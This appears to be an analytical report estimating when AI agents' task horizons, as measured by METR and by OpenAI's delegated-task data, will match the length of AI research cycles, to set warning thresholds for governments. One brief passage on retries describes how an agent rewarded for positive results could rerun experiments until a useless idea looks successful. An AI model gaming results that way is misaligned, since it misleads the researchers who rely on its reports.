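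Witkin's most important claim is that the errors also distort the trend. Experts might be only slightly faster than METR's contractors on very short tasks but much faster on long ones. If so, METR's range of task lengths is too wide, and the true horizon has grown more slowly than METR estimates.

The available evidence leans the other way. METR staff watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent 25–75% of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That overhead should matter less on longer tasks. Task horizons also grew faster on SWE-bench Verified, which uses times for people who know the code, than on METR's tasks. Neither finding establishes what happens on tasks that take days, for which METR has few real timings.

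One reader replied that the graph clearly contains some information, and that critics should write down predictions about where the trend will fail. For example, some commentators had expected the trend not to extend beyond software, but METR's comparison across fields suggests they were probably wrong. Another reader agreed with much of the criticism but thought the exact hours were nearly irrelevant if growth was exponential. That is a good defense of the growth rate, but a crossing date also depends on the hours.

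Kwa argues in the January note that the most important results are the slope of the long-run trend and a rough date for month-long tasks, and that no single model's horizon is precise. Doubling the horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI automates, because an agent that needs help half as often may have more complicated problems when it does need help.

Kwa is especially cautious about horizons of months or years. METR's tasks are self-contained, while most human projects of that length involve collaboration. If an AI had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could do a three-year project alone or only with a manager's usual feedback, because none of METR's tasks involve a back-and-forth with a person. The same uncertainty applies to a main-run improvement well before horizons reach three years, because such an improvement depends on agreement between several teams.

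### Which phases the horizon describes

Naam estimates that METR-style horizons at an 80% success rate are 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. Even if those ratios are right, a single ratio doesn't show the large differences between the phases of a research cycle.

The time horizon applies best to building, because writing and debugging code from a clear plan closely resembles METR's tasks. The main correction is for familiarity with the company's systems. The horizon applies fairly well to running an experiment when problems are easy to recognize, such as a crashed job that either restarts or doesn't, but less well to judging whether a strange jump in the model's error matters. Building and running make up about half of the hours in a small-scale test.

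Some analysis, such as calculating scores and comparing repeated runs, is ordinary programming, but deciding whether a model learned arithmetic or only the test's format may require someone to think of a new check. In communication, writing a summary is much easier to test than persuading another team to change its plans. For design, METR's evaluation-writing task is more relevant evidence than the task horizon, and the newest models perform only around that task's minimum standard.

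The time horizon hardly measures models' ability to decide which experiment to run, because METR's tasks come with the question already chosen. For a small-scale test, this phase takes an estimated 3 to 15 hours, but the fact that this is less than the best models' 27-hour horizon doesn't show that they can do it.

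## Reliability over a whole cycle

An agent whose 50% horizon equals the cycle length would fail about half of the cycles it attempted. That may be good enough if someone can easily spot the failures and start again, but if failures go unnoticed, even one in ten could be too many. Requiring 80% or 99% success makes the crossing date later, and how much later depends on how quickly an agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

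### The gap between the horizons

In its July 2025 comparison of fields, METR put the average slope on its own tasks at roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. At that slope, each doubling multiplies the odds of failure by $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. An agent that passes half of all 10-hour tasks would pass about 35% of 20-hour tasks.

In the formula for a horizon at any success rate, this slope corresponds to $\beta = 0.6/\ln 2$, or about 0.87. The ratios to the 50% horizon $h$ are then

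$$\frac{t_{80}}{h} = \left(\frac{1}{4}\right)^{1/0.87} \approx \frac{1}{5}, \qquad \frac{t_{99}}{h} = \left(\frac{1}{99}\right)^{1/0.87} \approx \frac{1}{200}$$

An agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours and a 99% horizon of eight minutes.

The 80% ratio agrees with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, which found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Both horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 and 207 days, so requiring a higher success rate delays the crossing date without changing the trend.

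The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons can be wider for newer models. In METR's March 2026 analysis, Claude Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of just over an hour, less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. Part of this gap comes from the model's failures on easy tasks, which flattened its curve. Other reasonable curves raised recent models' 80% horizons, at most doubling them.

Statisticians also disagree about how to account for differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which makes the 80% horizon much less certain than it looks when published as a single number. Moss argued in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. For what seems to be Claude Opus 4.5, METR's figure was 42 minutes. Moss's model gave 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only five minutes for tasks picked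 at random. Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR's method already comes close to describing a task picked at random, and Moss withdrew the claim that it described one of average difficulty. Barry's own model produced 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. Barry suspected that Moss's horizons were short because Moss included tasks whose human times were only estimated, which makes difficulty look more variable than it is.

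### A constant rate of failure

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate then halves with every additional horizon length:

$$p = 2^{-t/h}$$

Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* treats a task as a series of steps, any of which could end the attempt. On this model, an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours would complete 50% of 10-hour tasks, 25% of 20-hour tasks and 12.5% of 30-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, and its 99% horizon about a seventieth.

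The table shows the 50% horizon an agent would need to complete a 160-hour cycle at each success rate, if an hour of research were no harder than an hour of benchmark work. A cycle of that length, four working weeks, is within the range for a small-scale test.

| Success rate on the cycle | Horizon needed, logistic curve (hours) | Horizon needed, constant failure rate (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 160 | 160 |
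| 80% | 790 | 500 |
| 99% | 32,000 | 11,000 |

If task horizons double every 3.6 months, raising reliability from 50% to 80% would take another eight months on the logistic curve, or six with a constant failure rate. Raising it from 50% to 99% would take 28 months on the logistic curve, or 22 with a constant failure rate.

The curves differ more in their predictions for today's agents. An agent with a 27-hour horizon would complete the 160-hour cycle 18% of the time according to the logistic curve, but less than 2% of the time if its failure rate were constant.

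### Which curve fits better

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for survival data that lets the failure rate change over time. Its shape parameter is 1 if the rate is constant and below 1 if the rate falls. The parameter was below 1 for every model. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord abandoned the assumption of a constant rate because of this result. Compared with the new fits, that assumption had underestimated the chance of success on tasks longer than an agent's horizon and overestimated it on shorter ones.

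The data don't clearly favor either of the remaining curves. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was the better fit for seven models and the logistic curve for another seven. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on unseen groups of tasks, a logistic curve with the same slope for every model did best, and the Weibull did almost as well.

For a 160-hour cycle, the choice between the Weibull and logistic curves matters fairly little. With a shape parameter of 0.6, which Ord gives as typical, the Weibull curve predicts that the agent with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 13% of the time, compared with 18% for the logistic curve. Both predictions extend well past the longest task in the data.

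Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. The agent with the 27-hour horizon would therefore be 99% reliable only on tasks of about 24 seconds under the Weibull, compared with eight minutes under the logistic. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull as the more plausible mechanism but considers 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

More of the usual testing would not settle this. In METR's January note, Kwa estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, whereas version 1.1 has 228 tasks in total. Far fewer than 1% of the tasks could be broken or wrongly scored for the measurement to work. If 2% were impossible because of design mistakes, no agent could score above 98%, and every 99% horizon would be zero.

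#### Does the risk really fall during a task?

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a success curve can't establish that an agent's failure rate falls during a task, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern. This matters for long experiments because, if the rate did fall, an agent that got through the first week without failing would probably get through the second.

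For example, suppose that an agent has a 1% chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 20% chance in each hour of a hard one, and that half the tasks are hard. It would complete 51% of 10-hour tasks. Assuming a single constant failure rate, we would expect it to complete 26% of 20-hour tasks, but it would actually complete 41%, because nearly all the successes would be on easy tasks. The agent's hourly failure rate would seem to fall over time, although it stayed constant within each task.

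Repeated runs of the same task help to separate the two explanations because they show how much tasks of equal length differ. Zhao found no evidence in METR's repeated runs that the risk falls within a task. For the five strongest models in the original data, the runs suggested that it rises, but this result disappeared in version 1.1 when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The apparent rise could also mean that difficulty grows faster than human time does.

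Other experiments suggest why the risk might rise. *Staying on Task* (2026) gave models artificial tasks of increasing length and found that they understood the task but lost their place in it. Average performance fell by 62.8% as the text grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) also reports that the risk of failure accelerates, and that some agents' performance collapsed within sixteen steps of their own choosing. Neither study tested machine-learning research, where an agent can keep notes and look things up again, so both are weak evidence about a real cycle.

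### One long task or a chain of short ones

If the risk rises because errors and confusion build up, stopping an agent at intervals, checking its work and starting the next step fresh should help. Whether a company can do this depends on how a research cycle can be divided into steps.

Most of a cycle's steps depend on each other, so together they count as one long task in METR's sense, and a company can't assign them all at once. But some steps produce a result that someone can check before the next step begins. In the arithmetic example, the team can confirm that the worked solutions contain no duplicates before training begins.

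Splitting the work into shorter tasks helps only if a failure at one step is caught before it ruins the rest. On the logistic curve, an agent with a 160-hour horizon completes a 16-hour task 88% of the time. If a 160-hour cycle were ten such tasks in a row that failed independently, the agent would complete all ten only 28% of the time, compared with 50% for a single 160-hour task. With a constant failure rate, both figures would be 50%.

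The number of steps that matter may also be much smaller than the number of actions. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run in which an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two of them, renaming an account and sending a message to the wrong person, changed anything outside the run. Similarly, most commands in an experiment are easy to repeat, while a few choices, such as which data to filter out, affect everything that follows.

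### How much checking and retrying help

Without checks, a chain of ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, succeeds 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time. If a perfect check follows each step and the agent gets one retry per step, a step fails only when both attempts do. With independent attempts, that happens 1% of the time, so the chain succeeds 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90% of the time. On average, the retries add at most 10% to the number of steps the agent runs.

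Real attempts aren't independent, because agents tend to fail the same tasks every time. The last column of the table assumes that the agent always fails 5% of steps and fails the others on about one attempt in 19, which keeps the success rate on a first attempt at 90%.

| Attempts allowed per step | Chain succeeds, independent attempts | Chain succeeds, 5% of steps impossible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
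| 2 | 90% | 58% |
| 3 | 99% | 60% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 60% |

After the first retry, almost all remaining failures are on steps the agent can't do. A person or a different model would have to take over.

METR's data suggest that the last column is more realistic. Zhao cites an analysis of the task length at which an agent succeeds four times in a row half the time. That length was about 2.3 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. If attempts were independent, it would be about seven times shorter, assuming METR's average slope. Agents are therefore more consistent than their 80% horizons might suggest, so they are easier to rely on for work they are known to do well, but retries are less useful for everything else.

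The same problem affects estimates of how close today's agents are to completing a whole cycle. On the logistic curve, an agent with a 27-hour horizon completes a 16-hour step 61% of the time. If it had three independent attempts at each of ten steps, with perfect checks, it would finish the 160-hour chain 55% of the time, and the crossing date for such a cycle would already have passed. But if a fifth of all such steps were impossible for the agent, it could finish at most 11% of these chains, however many attempts it had.

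An agent can also test its own work during an ordinary METR run, so its measured horizon already reflects some checking and correction. An outside check helps only if it catches mistakes the agent missed.

#### Steps that nobody can check

An agent has to know that a step failed before it can usefully retry it. Without a check, running the step again produces a second answer and no way to tell which is right. Suppose that seven of the ten steps have perfect checks and unlimited independent retries, while the other three have no checks and each succeed 90% of the time. The whole chain then succeeds 73% of the time. If those three each succeed only 60% of the time, the figure falls to 22%.

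Partial checks are still valuable. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, each check catches 80% of errors, and the agent repeats any step that fails its check, the chain succeeds 80% of the time. But the remaining failures all look correct, because their errors passed the checks.

An early mistake of this kind can waste the whole cycle. For example, if leaked test questions go unnoticed, every later step can pass its own check and the conclusion will still be false, because those checks don't cover the leak.

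In research, retrying can create errors. A team can safely restart a training run after a machine crashes, but it shouldn't repeat an experiment until the result looks good. If a useless idea has a 5% chance of appearing to work in one test, it has about a 40% chance of appearing to work at least once in ten independent tests. An agent rewarded for positive results would have a reason to keep trying. Checking the work therefore requires judging whether the experiment was sound, which is much harder to automate than checking whether the score went up.

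The decide, design and analyze phases contain most of the steps without good checks. For instance, Newsroom America notes that it takes a long time to confirm whether a research direction was a good choice. A company may therefore discover a poor choice long after it could have retried the step. Building and running have better checks, so frequent checkpoints could shorten the horizon an agent needs for those phases without shortening it much for the others.

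### Which success rate should trigger a warning

In the January note, METR's Kwa points out that some tasks are worth automating only at success rates above 98%, because reliability is critical and failures are hard to detect. A flagship training run is a good example. For most small experiments, though, a company can accept many failures if they are easy to detect.

Suppose a person needs 12 hours to check an agent's attempt at a 120-hour small-scale test. If the agent succeeds with probability $p$ and each attempt is independent, the human work per completed test averages $12/p$ hours:

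| Agent's success rate | Human hours per completed test |
|---|---|
| 10% | 120 |
| 50% | 24 |
| 80% | 15 |
| 99% | 12 |

At 10% reliability, the agent saves no labor. At 50%, it saves 80% of the labor, and raising reliability to 99% saves only 12 more hours. A government that waited for 99% would therefore get its warning after most of the change had happened.

Two corrections reduce the estimated savings at a 50% success rate. If the agent always completes half of the experiments and never completes the others, a person would have to check every attempt and then do half of the experiments by hand, for an average of 72 hours per experiment. Checking may also take longer than 12 hours, since experts needed tens of hours to grade a PaperBench replication. At 40 hours per check, an agent with a 50% success rate would cut the human work only from 120 hours to 80, even if each attempt had an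 independent chance of success.

Failed attempts use computing as well as people's time. A retry needs little computing if the agent's mistake comes to light before training starts, but if it comes to light only after three weeks of training, a 50% success rate roughly doubles the computing needed for each completed experiment. It is therefore reasonable to assume that retries need little computing for variations and many small-scale tests, but not for main-run improvements.

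Companies already seem to benefit from agents that fail often. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses METR's assessment of Anthropic to estimate that AI is speeding up progress there by a factor of 1.7. At the time, METR's best 50% horizon for public models was far below the length of a typical small-scale test. The estimate depends on METR's uncertain guess about AI's share of the acceleration, and people still step in often when they delegate real work to agents. But it suggests that research can change substantially before agents complete whole cycles even half the time.

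The 50% horizon is the best choice for a first warning because it is the easiest to measure and because agents at that level could already save a company a lot of labor. The 80% horizon better matches the claim that agents complete cycles reliably, and a government could use it for a later, stricter threshold. At either rate, failures could go unnoticed, so a company that reports how often its agents complete experiments should also report how often a later review finds that a "completed" experiment was wrong.

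## What agents complete inside AI companies

Using benchmark curves to estimate success rates on real research requires several assumptions about how the two compare. OpenAI has started to publish more direct evidence by counting how often its agents succeed at tasks its researchers give them. In October 2026, agents completed, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

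A delegated-task horizon is a time horizon computed from figures like these instead of from a benchmark. By this measure, OpenAI's 50% horizon for October is a little over two hours, about a twelfth of the 27 hours that the best public models reach on METR's tasks.

### How OpenAI scores the tasks

Nobody times a researcher on a task that an agent has already done, and most real tasks have no program to score them. OpenAI therefore uses an AI agent, which its September post calls an agentic classifier, to examine researchers' sessions with coding agents. The classifier estimates how long each task would have taken a person and looks for evidence of whether the coding agent succeeded. OpenAI then groups the tasks by estimated time and calculates a success rate for each group.

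The estimated times are one weak point. When METR checked experts' estimates for its own tasks, a fifth were off by more than a factor of four, and a classifier may do no better. As with METR's baseline times, a consistent error would shift the horizon without changing its growth rate. But if the classifier changed over the year, for example because OpenAI put a newer model in it, that could make the horizon appear to grow or hide real growth.

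OpenAI also leaves out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. In the arithmetic experiment, checking whether an agent removed the duplicates from the worked solutions is easy, but learning whether it picked good tests might take weeks. Agents tend to do worse on work that is hard to check, so leaving it out probably raises their measured success rate. If a fifth of all two-to-four-hour tasks had uncertain outcomes, the true October success rate could be from 37% to 57%.

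The sample also covers more than research narrowly defined, because OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

### Success by length and type of work

The Rundown AI gives figures from OpenAI's November post for two groups of tasks:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
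| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The odds of success (successes per failure) rose 2.9-fold on the shorter tasks and 3.6-fold on the longer ones, so agents improved somewhat more at longer work.

Agents succeed considerably more often when people help. According to OpenAI's September post, over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention. If the two posts count successes in the same way, the 13% of tasks that agents completed alone in March made up less than half of all successes, so the success rate including help was above 26%. A researcher might intervene only to add a request, so the unaided rate could understate what agents can do alone. It is still the better rate for estimating a crossing date, because an agent that needs a person halfway through an experiment has not completed the cycle.

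Better models may not explain all of the rise in success rates since March. The Rundown AI points out that the mix of tasks changed, so researchers may have become better at choosing what to delegate. If they learn that agents are bad at a certain kind of code and stop delegating it, the success rate will go up. But OpenAI says researchers also started delegating higher-level and longer tasks. If the tasks within each length group became harder too, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving an old agent and a new one the same sample of past tasks.

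Success also varies widely with the type of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model to answer requests).

The 79% for monitoring training runs and the 25% for inference code are roughly the reverse of what one might expect, since METR's benchmark mostly tests coding and Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as particularly tricky. One likely reason is that many checks on a training run are simple, such as noticing that a job has crashed, whereas the inference code at a company with more than a billion users has to be extremely efficient and takes a long time to learn. If both kinds of task take people equally long, the gap between 79% and 25% corresponds to a 16-fold difference in time horizon at METR's average slope.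 The 79% matters more for a research cycle, because an experiment needs its training runs monitored but usually doesn't need new inference code.

Neither figure covers choosing what to study. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI's researchers still criticized agents' research judgment in interviews and complained about "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that were discussed in the interviews. But they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped generate key insights about pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. These are a few people's impressions, but they suggest that agents have begun to contribute to the phase of research that METR's tasks hardly test.

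Researchers use agents heavily despite the failures. In October, the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in mid-August. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, although some of that time will have gone into failed attempts. OpenAI asked 101 people what share of their team they would give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%.

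### How fast the delegated-task horizon is growing

A success rate that doubles in seven months does not mean that the horizon doubles in seven months. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of the odds of success falls by a fixed amount $s$ each time tasks become twice as long. If $s$ stays the same, the number of times the horizon doubled between March and October is the rise in the log-odds divided by $s$:

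$$\text{doublings} = \frac{1}{s}\left(\ln\frac{0.46}{0.54} - \ln\frac{0.23}{0.77}\right) \approx \frac{1.05}{s}$$

Dividing seven months by this number gives a doubling time of about $6.7s$ months. A flatter curve implies faster growth, because when the curve is flat, an agent needs a much longer horizon to raise its success rate at any given task length.

The table shows the result for several slopes. The horizons are calculated by counting a typical two-to-four-hour task as 2.8 hours, the geometric mean of two and four.

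| Slope $s$ | 50% horizon in March (minutes) | 50% horizon in October (hours) | Doubling time from 2–4-hour tasks (months) | Doubling time from 4–8-hour tasks (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 0.46 | 27 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 42 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.69 | 50 | 2.4 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| 1.0 | 73 | 2.5 | 6.7 | 5.5 |

The October horizon hardly depends on the slope, because 46% is close to 50%. Almost all of the uncertainty about growth comes from the March horizon, because estimating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than two hours.

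At METR's average slope of 0.6, the doubling times for the two groups of tasks are 4.0 and 3.3 months, compared with the 3.6 months that Kinniment and colleagues report for the benchmark.

OpenAI's figures include success rates at two task lengths, so we can roughly estimate the slope. It was about 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Using each month's own slope, the 50% horizon rose from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. A doubling time of three to five months therefore seems reasonable, before allowing for changes in what researchers delegate.

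Sampling error could make this range much wider. OpenAI's September chart left out points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which suggests that some groups are small. If each of the two success rates for two-to-four-hour tasks came from 100 tasks, a 95% interval for the doubling time at a slope of 0.6 would run from about 2.5 to 10 months.

### Naam's comparison with the benchmark

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, published the comparison of benchmark horizons with OpenAI's and Google's internal results in November. (It did not mark a change of mind. Naam (2026), in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, had given a skeptic's view of AI that improves itself two months earlier.)

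Naam gets the ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google by comparing 80% horizons for matched models, with the benchmark horizons converted from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The ratios for AI 2027, a 2025 scenario in which AI rapidly automates its own development, are 111 and 114. Using the best model available from any company on September 1, whose converted 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, Naam also gets ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google.

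Dividing 26.7 hours by those last two ratios gives Naam's estimates of the 80% horizon for the companies' agents, which are about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

The OpenAI figure agrees fairly well with the published success rates. Extending the October curve to 80% success gives a horizon of 16 minutes. Both numbers are uncertain because 16 minutes is far below the two-to-eight-hour tasks that determine the curve. However, OpenAI sorts tasks into several groups, and Naam may have used shorter ones as well.

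Naam takes Google's data from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes how Google built and tested the model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists the card as updated on October 13, 2026. Companies can define a delegated task, a success and an intervention in different ways, so a difference as small as nine versus 12 minutes is weak evidence of which company has the better agents.

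#### The gap at 50% success

The 50% horizon makes more sense for a first warning, and the gap there is much smaller, with METR's 27 hours about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. The ratio is larger at 80% because the October curve for delegated tasks is flatter than METR's average curve, so its horizon shrinks more as the required success rate rises.

Familiarity with the code could alone account for the whole 12-fold gap if OpenAI's classifier estimates the time for someone who already knows the company's systems, while METR times outsiders. A factor of 12 is within the 5- to 18-fold difference between METR's contractors and the staff who knew the code.

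#### Is the gap widening?

The success rates for March and October support Naam's finding that OpenAI's 80% horizon is growing much more slowly than METR's trend. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, a horizon would grow 3.8-fold in those seven months. On OpenAI's delegated tasks, the 80% horizon grew 1.3-fold, from 13 minutes to 16, while the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold.

The 80% horizon grew slowly partly because the fitted curve became flatter. Agents improved more on four-to-eight-hour tasks than on two-to-four-hour ones, so a logistic curve fitted to both groups predicts less improvement on very short tasks. It would be odd to conclude from this that agents are falling behind. Success rates on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would show directly whether the 80% horizon has stalled.

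### Objections to the comparison

Naam's article lists three objections that critics have raised. They affect the ratios by very different amounts.

#### The benchmark horizons are estimates

Naam's figure of 26.7 hours is a conversion, not a METR measurement. METR measured a 50% horizon of 27 hours, which implies an 80% horizon of about 5.4 hours at METR's average slope. Using 5.4 hours instead reduces the ratio from 133 to 27 for OpenAI and from 177 to 36 for Google.

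The objection is therefore strong against the larger pair of ratios, but 27 and 36 are not far below the 33 and 41 that Naam gets by matching models. They could still be too high, because Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same is true of the newest models, the ratio for OpenAI is at most about 13.

#### Anthropic may be ahead

If the best public models come from Anthropic, comparing them with OpenAI's internal results combines two gaps, one between companies and one between benchmarks and real work. The gap between companies could explain why the ratio for OpenAI is 133 with the best available model but 33 with matched models. It can't explain the ratio of 33 if the matching works as intended.

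Anthropic's internal agents might do better on real tasks than OpenAI's, but Anthropic has not released comparable data. Its index shows that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises, so the 26% can't be compared with the success rates of OpenAI's agents working unaided. Naam criticizes Anthropic for publishing less than OpenAI and wants companies to compete on openness.

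#### Some tasks were impossible

Researchers sometimes assign tasks that nobody could complete, for example because a file is missing or the idea behind the task is wrong. If more than 20% of tasks are impossible, there is no 80% horizon.

This objection could change the results more than the other two. Suppose that exactly 20% of the tasks in each group were impossible and that we want the horizon on the rest. In October, agents would then have completed 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and 44% of the possible four-to-eight-hour ones. Fitting curves to the adjusted rates gives the following horizons:

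| Horizon | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, every task possible | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5.0 |
| 50%, a fifth impossible | 72 minutes | 4.1 hours | 3.9 |
| 80%, every task possible | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 |
| 80%, a fifth impossible | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6.0 |

If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, METR's horizons would be only about seven times as long as OpenAI's at both success rates, and most of the apparent stagnation at 80% would disappear. As agents improve, impossible tasks make up a growing share of their failures, which flattens the curve even if the agents are getting better at all the possible tasks.

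The 20% is only an illustration, and the true share could be much smaller. Removing impossible tasks also slightly favors agents, because part of a researcher's job is to notice when a request makes no sense and suggest something else, and an agent that spends a day on a hopeless task has failed to do that. Having experts attempt a sample of the delegated tasks would show how many of the agents' failures an expert would have avoided.

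Given these objections, a conversion factor of roughly 7 to 12 at 50% success fits OpenAI's data better than Naam's 33. His figure could still be about right for someone who needs 80% reliability on whatever tasks researchers ask for.

### From delegated tasks to whole experiments

Even an eight-hour task is shorter than the middle estimate for a variation, the smallest kind of research cycle. If the October curve continued, agents would complete 27% of 10-hour tasks and 7% of 120-hour tasks unaided. With METR's steeper slope of 0.6, they would complete 22% and 3%. These estimates fit OpenAI's statement that its automated research intern can handle some tasks that would take an expert a few days, because an agent can complete some of those tasks while failing most of them.

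These percentages are probably too high for research cycles, because a person has already chosen and described each delegated task. For example, an agent that tests a new data mixture did not have to decide whether the mixture was worth testing, and someone else may interpret the scores. Researchers also delegate more of the work that they expect agents to do well.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks this difference will persist. Responding to Anthropic's chart, in which the highest level of automation was still at 0%, he argues that delegating a task is not the same as automating it, and that automating every task would not automate the whole process. In his view, AI can take over whatever people understand well enough to specify, but people are left with the work between those tasks that is hard to formalize. He cites software engineering as a precedent. AI now writes nearly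 all the code at many companies, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster.

Google DeepMind's safety report for its own model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), is consistent with this. It finds that some components of AI research are becoming automated while people remain involved, and that the process from end to end has not sped up significantly.

The precedent is weaker for a single experiment than for a company. A variation has few gaps between its tasks, so an agent that can do all of them might need little more to complete the variation. But if Narayanan is right about larger projects, the success rate on delegated tasks could approach 100% while agents still completed almost no main-run improvements alone. In that case, a government that asked companies only for the success rate would get its warning too early. It would do better to also ask how many experiments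 ran from hypothesis to conclusion without a person stepping in.

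## Calculating when the horizon reaches the cycle length, and how much warning that leaves

A crossing date depends on how many times the horizon has to double before it equals the cycle length. If a benchmark hour were worth exactly one research hour, the wait would be

$$\text{months to crossing} = d \times \log_2\frac{L}{H}$$

where $L$ is the cycle length, $H$ is the current horizon and $d$ is the doubling time in months. The base-2 logarithm counts the doublings. For example, a 27-hour horizon reaches 216 hours after three doublings (54, 108, 216), which would take 10.8 months at 3.6 months each.

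The wait starts at the measured model's release, not when METR published the measurement. Kinniment and colleagues published the 27-hour figure on November 20, 2026. An evaluation usually takes at least a week or two, so the model probably came out by early November, and this section counts from November 1. If the model came out in September, all the dates here are about two months too late. They illustrate how the inputs combine and are not forecasts.

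### Starting from 27 benchmark hours

At 40 hours a week, 167 hours is about a month of work, 500 hours a quarter and 2,000 hours a year. With a 27-hour horizon and a 3.6-month doubling time, the formula gives:

| Cycle length (hours) | Doublings needed | Months to crossing | Crossing date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.6 | 2.0 | January 2027 |
| 167 | 2.6 | 9.5 | August 2027 |
| 500 | 4.2 | 15.2 | February 2028 |
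| 2,000 | 6.2 | 22.4 | September 2028 |

A 40-hour cycle falls between the estimated ranges for a variation and a small-scale test. A 167-hour cycle is a fairly long small-scale test, and the other two cycles are main-run improvements.

For a 10-hour variation, the middle estimate, the formula gives minus five months, which would mean that agents have been completing half of all variations unaided since about May 2026. But extending OpenAI's October curve gives a success rate of 27% on 10-hour tasks, even though a person has already chosen and described those tasks. The uncorrected dates are therefore probably too early.

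Two corrections make them later. Requiring 80% success instead of 50% multiplies the horizon an agent needs by about five at METR's average slope, and a conversion factor multiplies it again. If $r$ is the multiplier for reliability and $c$ is the conversion factor, the formula becomes

$$\text{months to crossing} = d \times \log_2\frac{L \times c \times r}{H}$$

Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, each correction adds a fixed number of months, whatever the cycle length. The 80% requirement adds 8.3 months and a tenfold conversion factor adds 12.

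| Cycle length (hours) | No correction (months) | 80% success (months) | Tenfold conversion (months) | Both (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.0 | 10.3 | 14.0 | 22.3 |
| 167 | 9.5 | 17.7 | 21.4 | 29.7 |
| 500 | 15.2 | 23.4 | 27.1 | 35.4 |
| 2,000 | 22.4 | 30.6 | 34.3 | 42.6 |

With both corrections, the crossing date for a 40-hour cycle moves from January 2027 to September 2028, and the one for a 2,000-hour cycle moves to May 2030.

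The reliability correction could be larger than eight months. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was less than a tenth of its 50% horizon, and a tenfold gap would add 12 months.

A factor of ten is within the range of 7 to 12 that fits OpenAI's data at 50% success. At 80% success, the same data imply a factor of about 20, which would add almost four months to the last column. But the factor could be much smaller for long experiments if it mostly reflects the time an outsider needs to learn the code. If that takes 40 hours, the factor for a 120-hour test is 1.33, which adds a month and a half compared with using no factor.

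### Starting from delegated tasks

A forecaster can avoid the conversion factor by starting from work that researchers actually hand to agents. Depending on the slope, OpenAI's October success rates put the 50% horizon at 2.0 to 2.5 hours. Using the top of that range gives:

| Cycle length (hours) | Doublings needed | Months, doubling every 3.6 months | Months, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
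| 40 | 4.0 | 14.4 | 28.0 |
| 167 | 6.1 | 21.8 | 42.4 |
| 500 | 7.6 | 27.5 | 53.5 |
| 2,000 | 9.6 | 34.7 | 67.5 |

At the faster rate, these waits are within half a month of those for a tenfold conversion factor, because 27 hours divided by ten is 2.7 hours. The agreement doesn't independently support either set of dates, since OpenAI's figures are part of the reason for choosing a factor of ten.

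The slower rate is close to the long-run rate of horizon growth on METR's benchmark. It may be a better estimate for research, because Naam found that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew slowly. Part of the measured growth may also come from better choices about what to delegate, in which case the agents' horizon doubles more slowly than measured.

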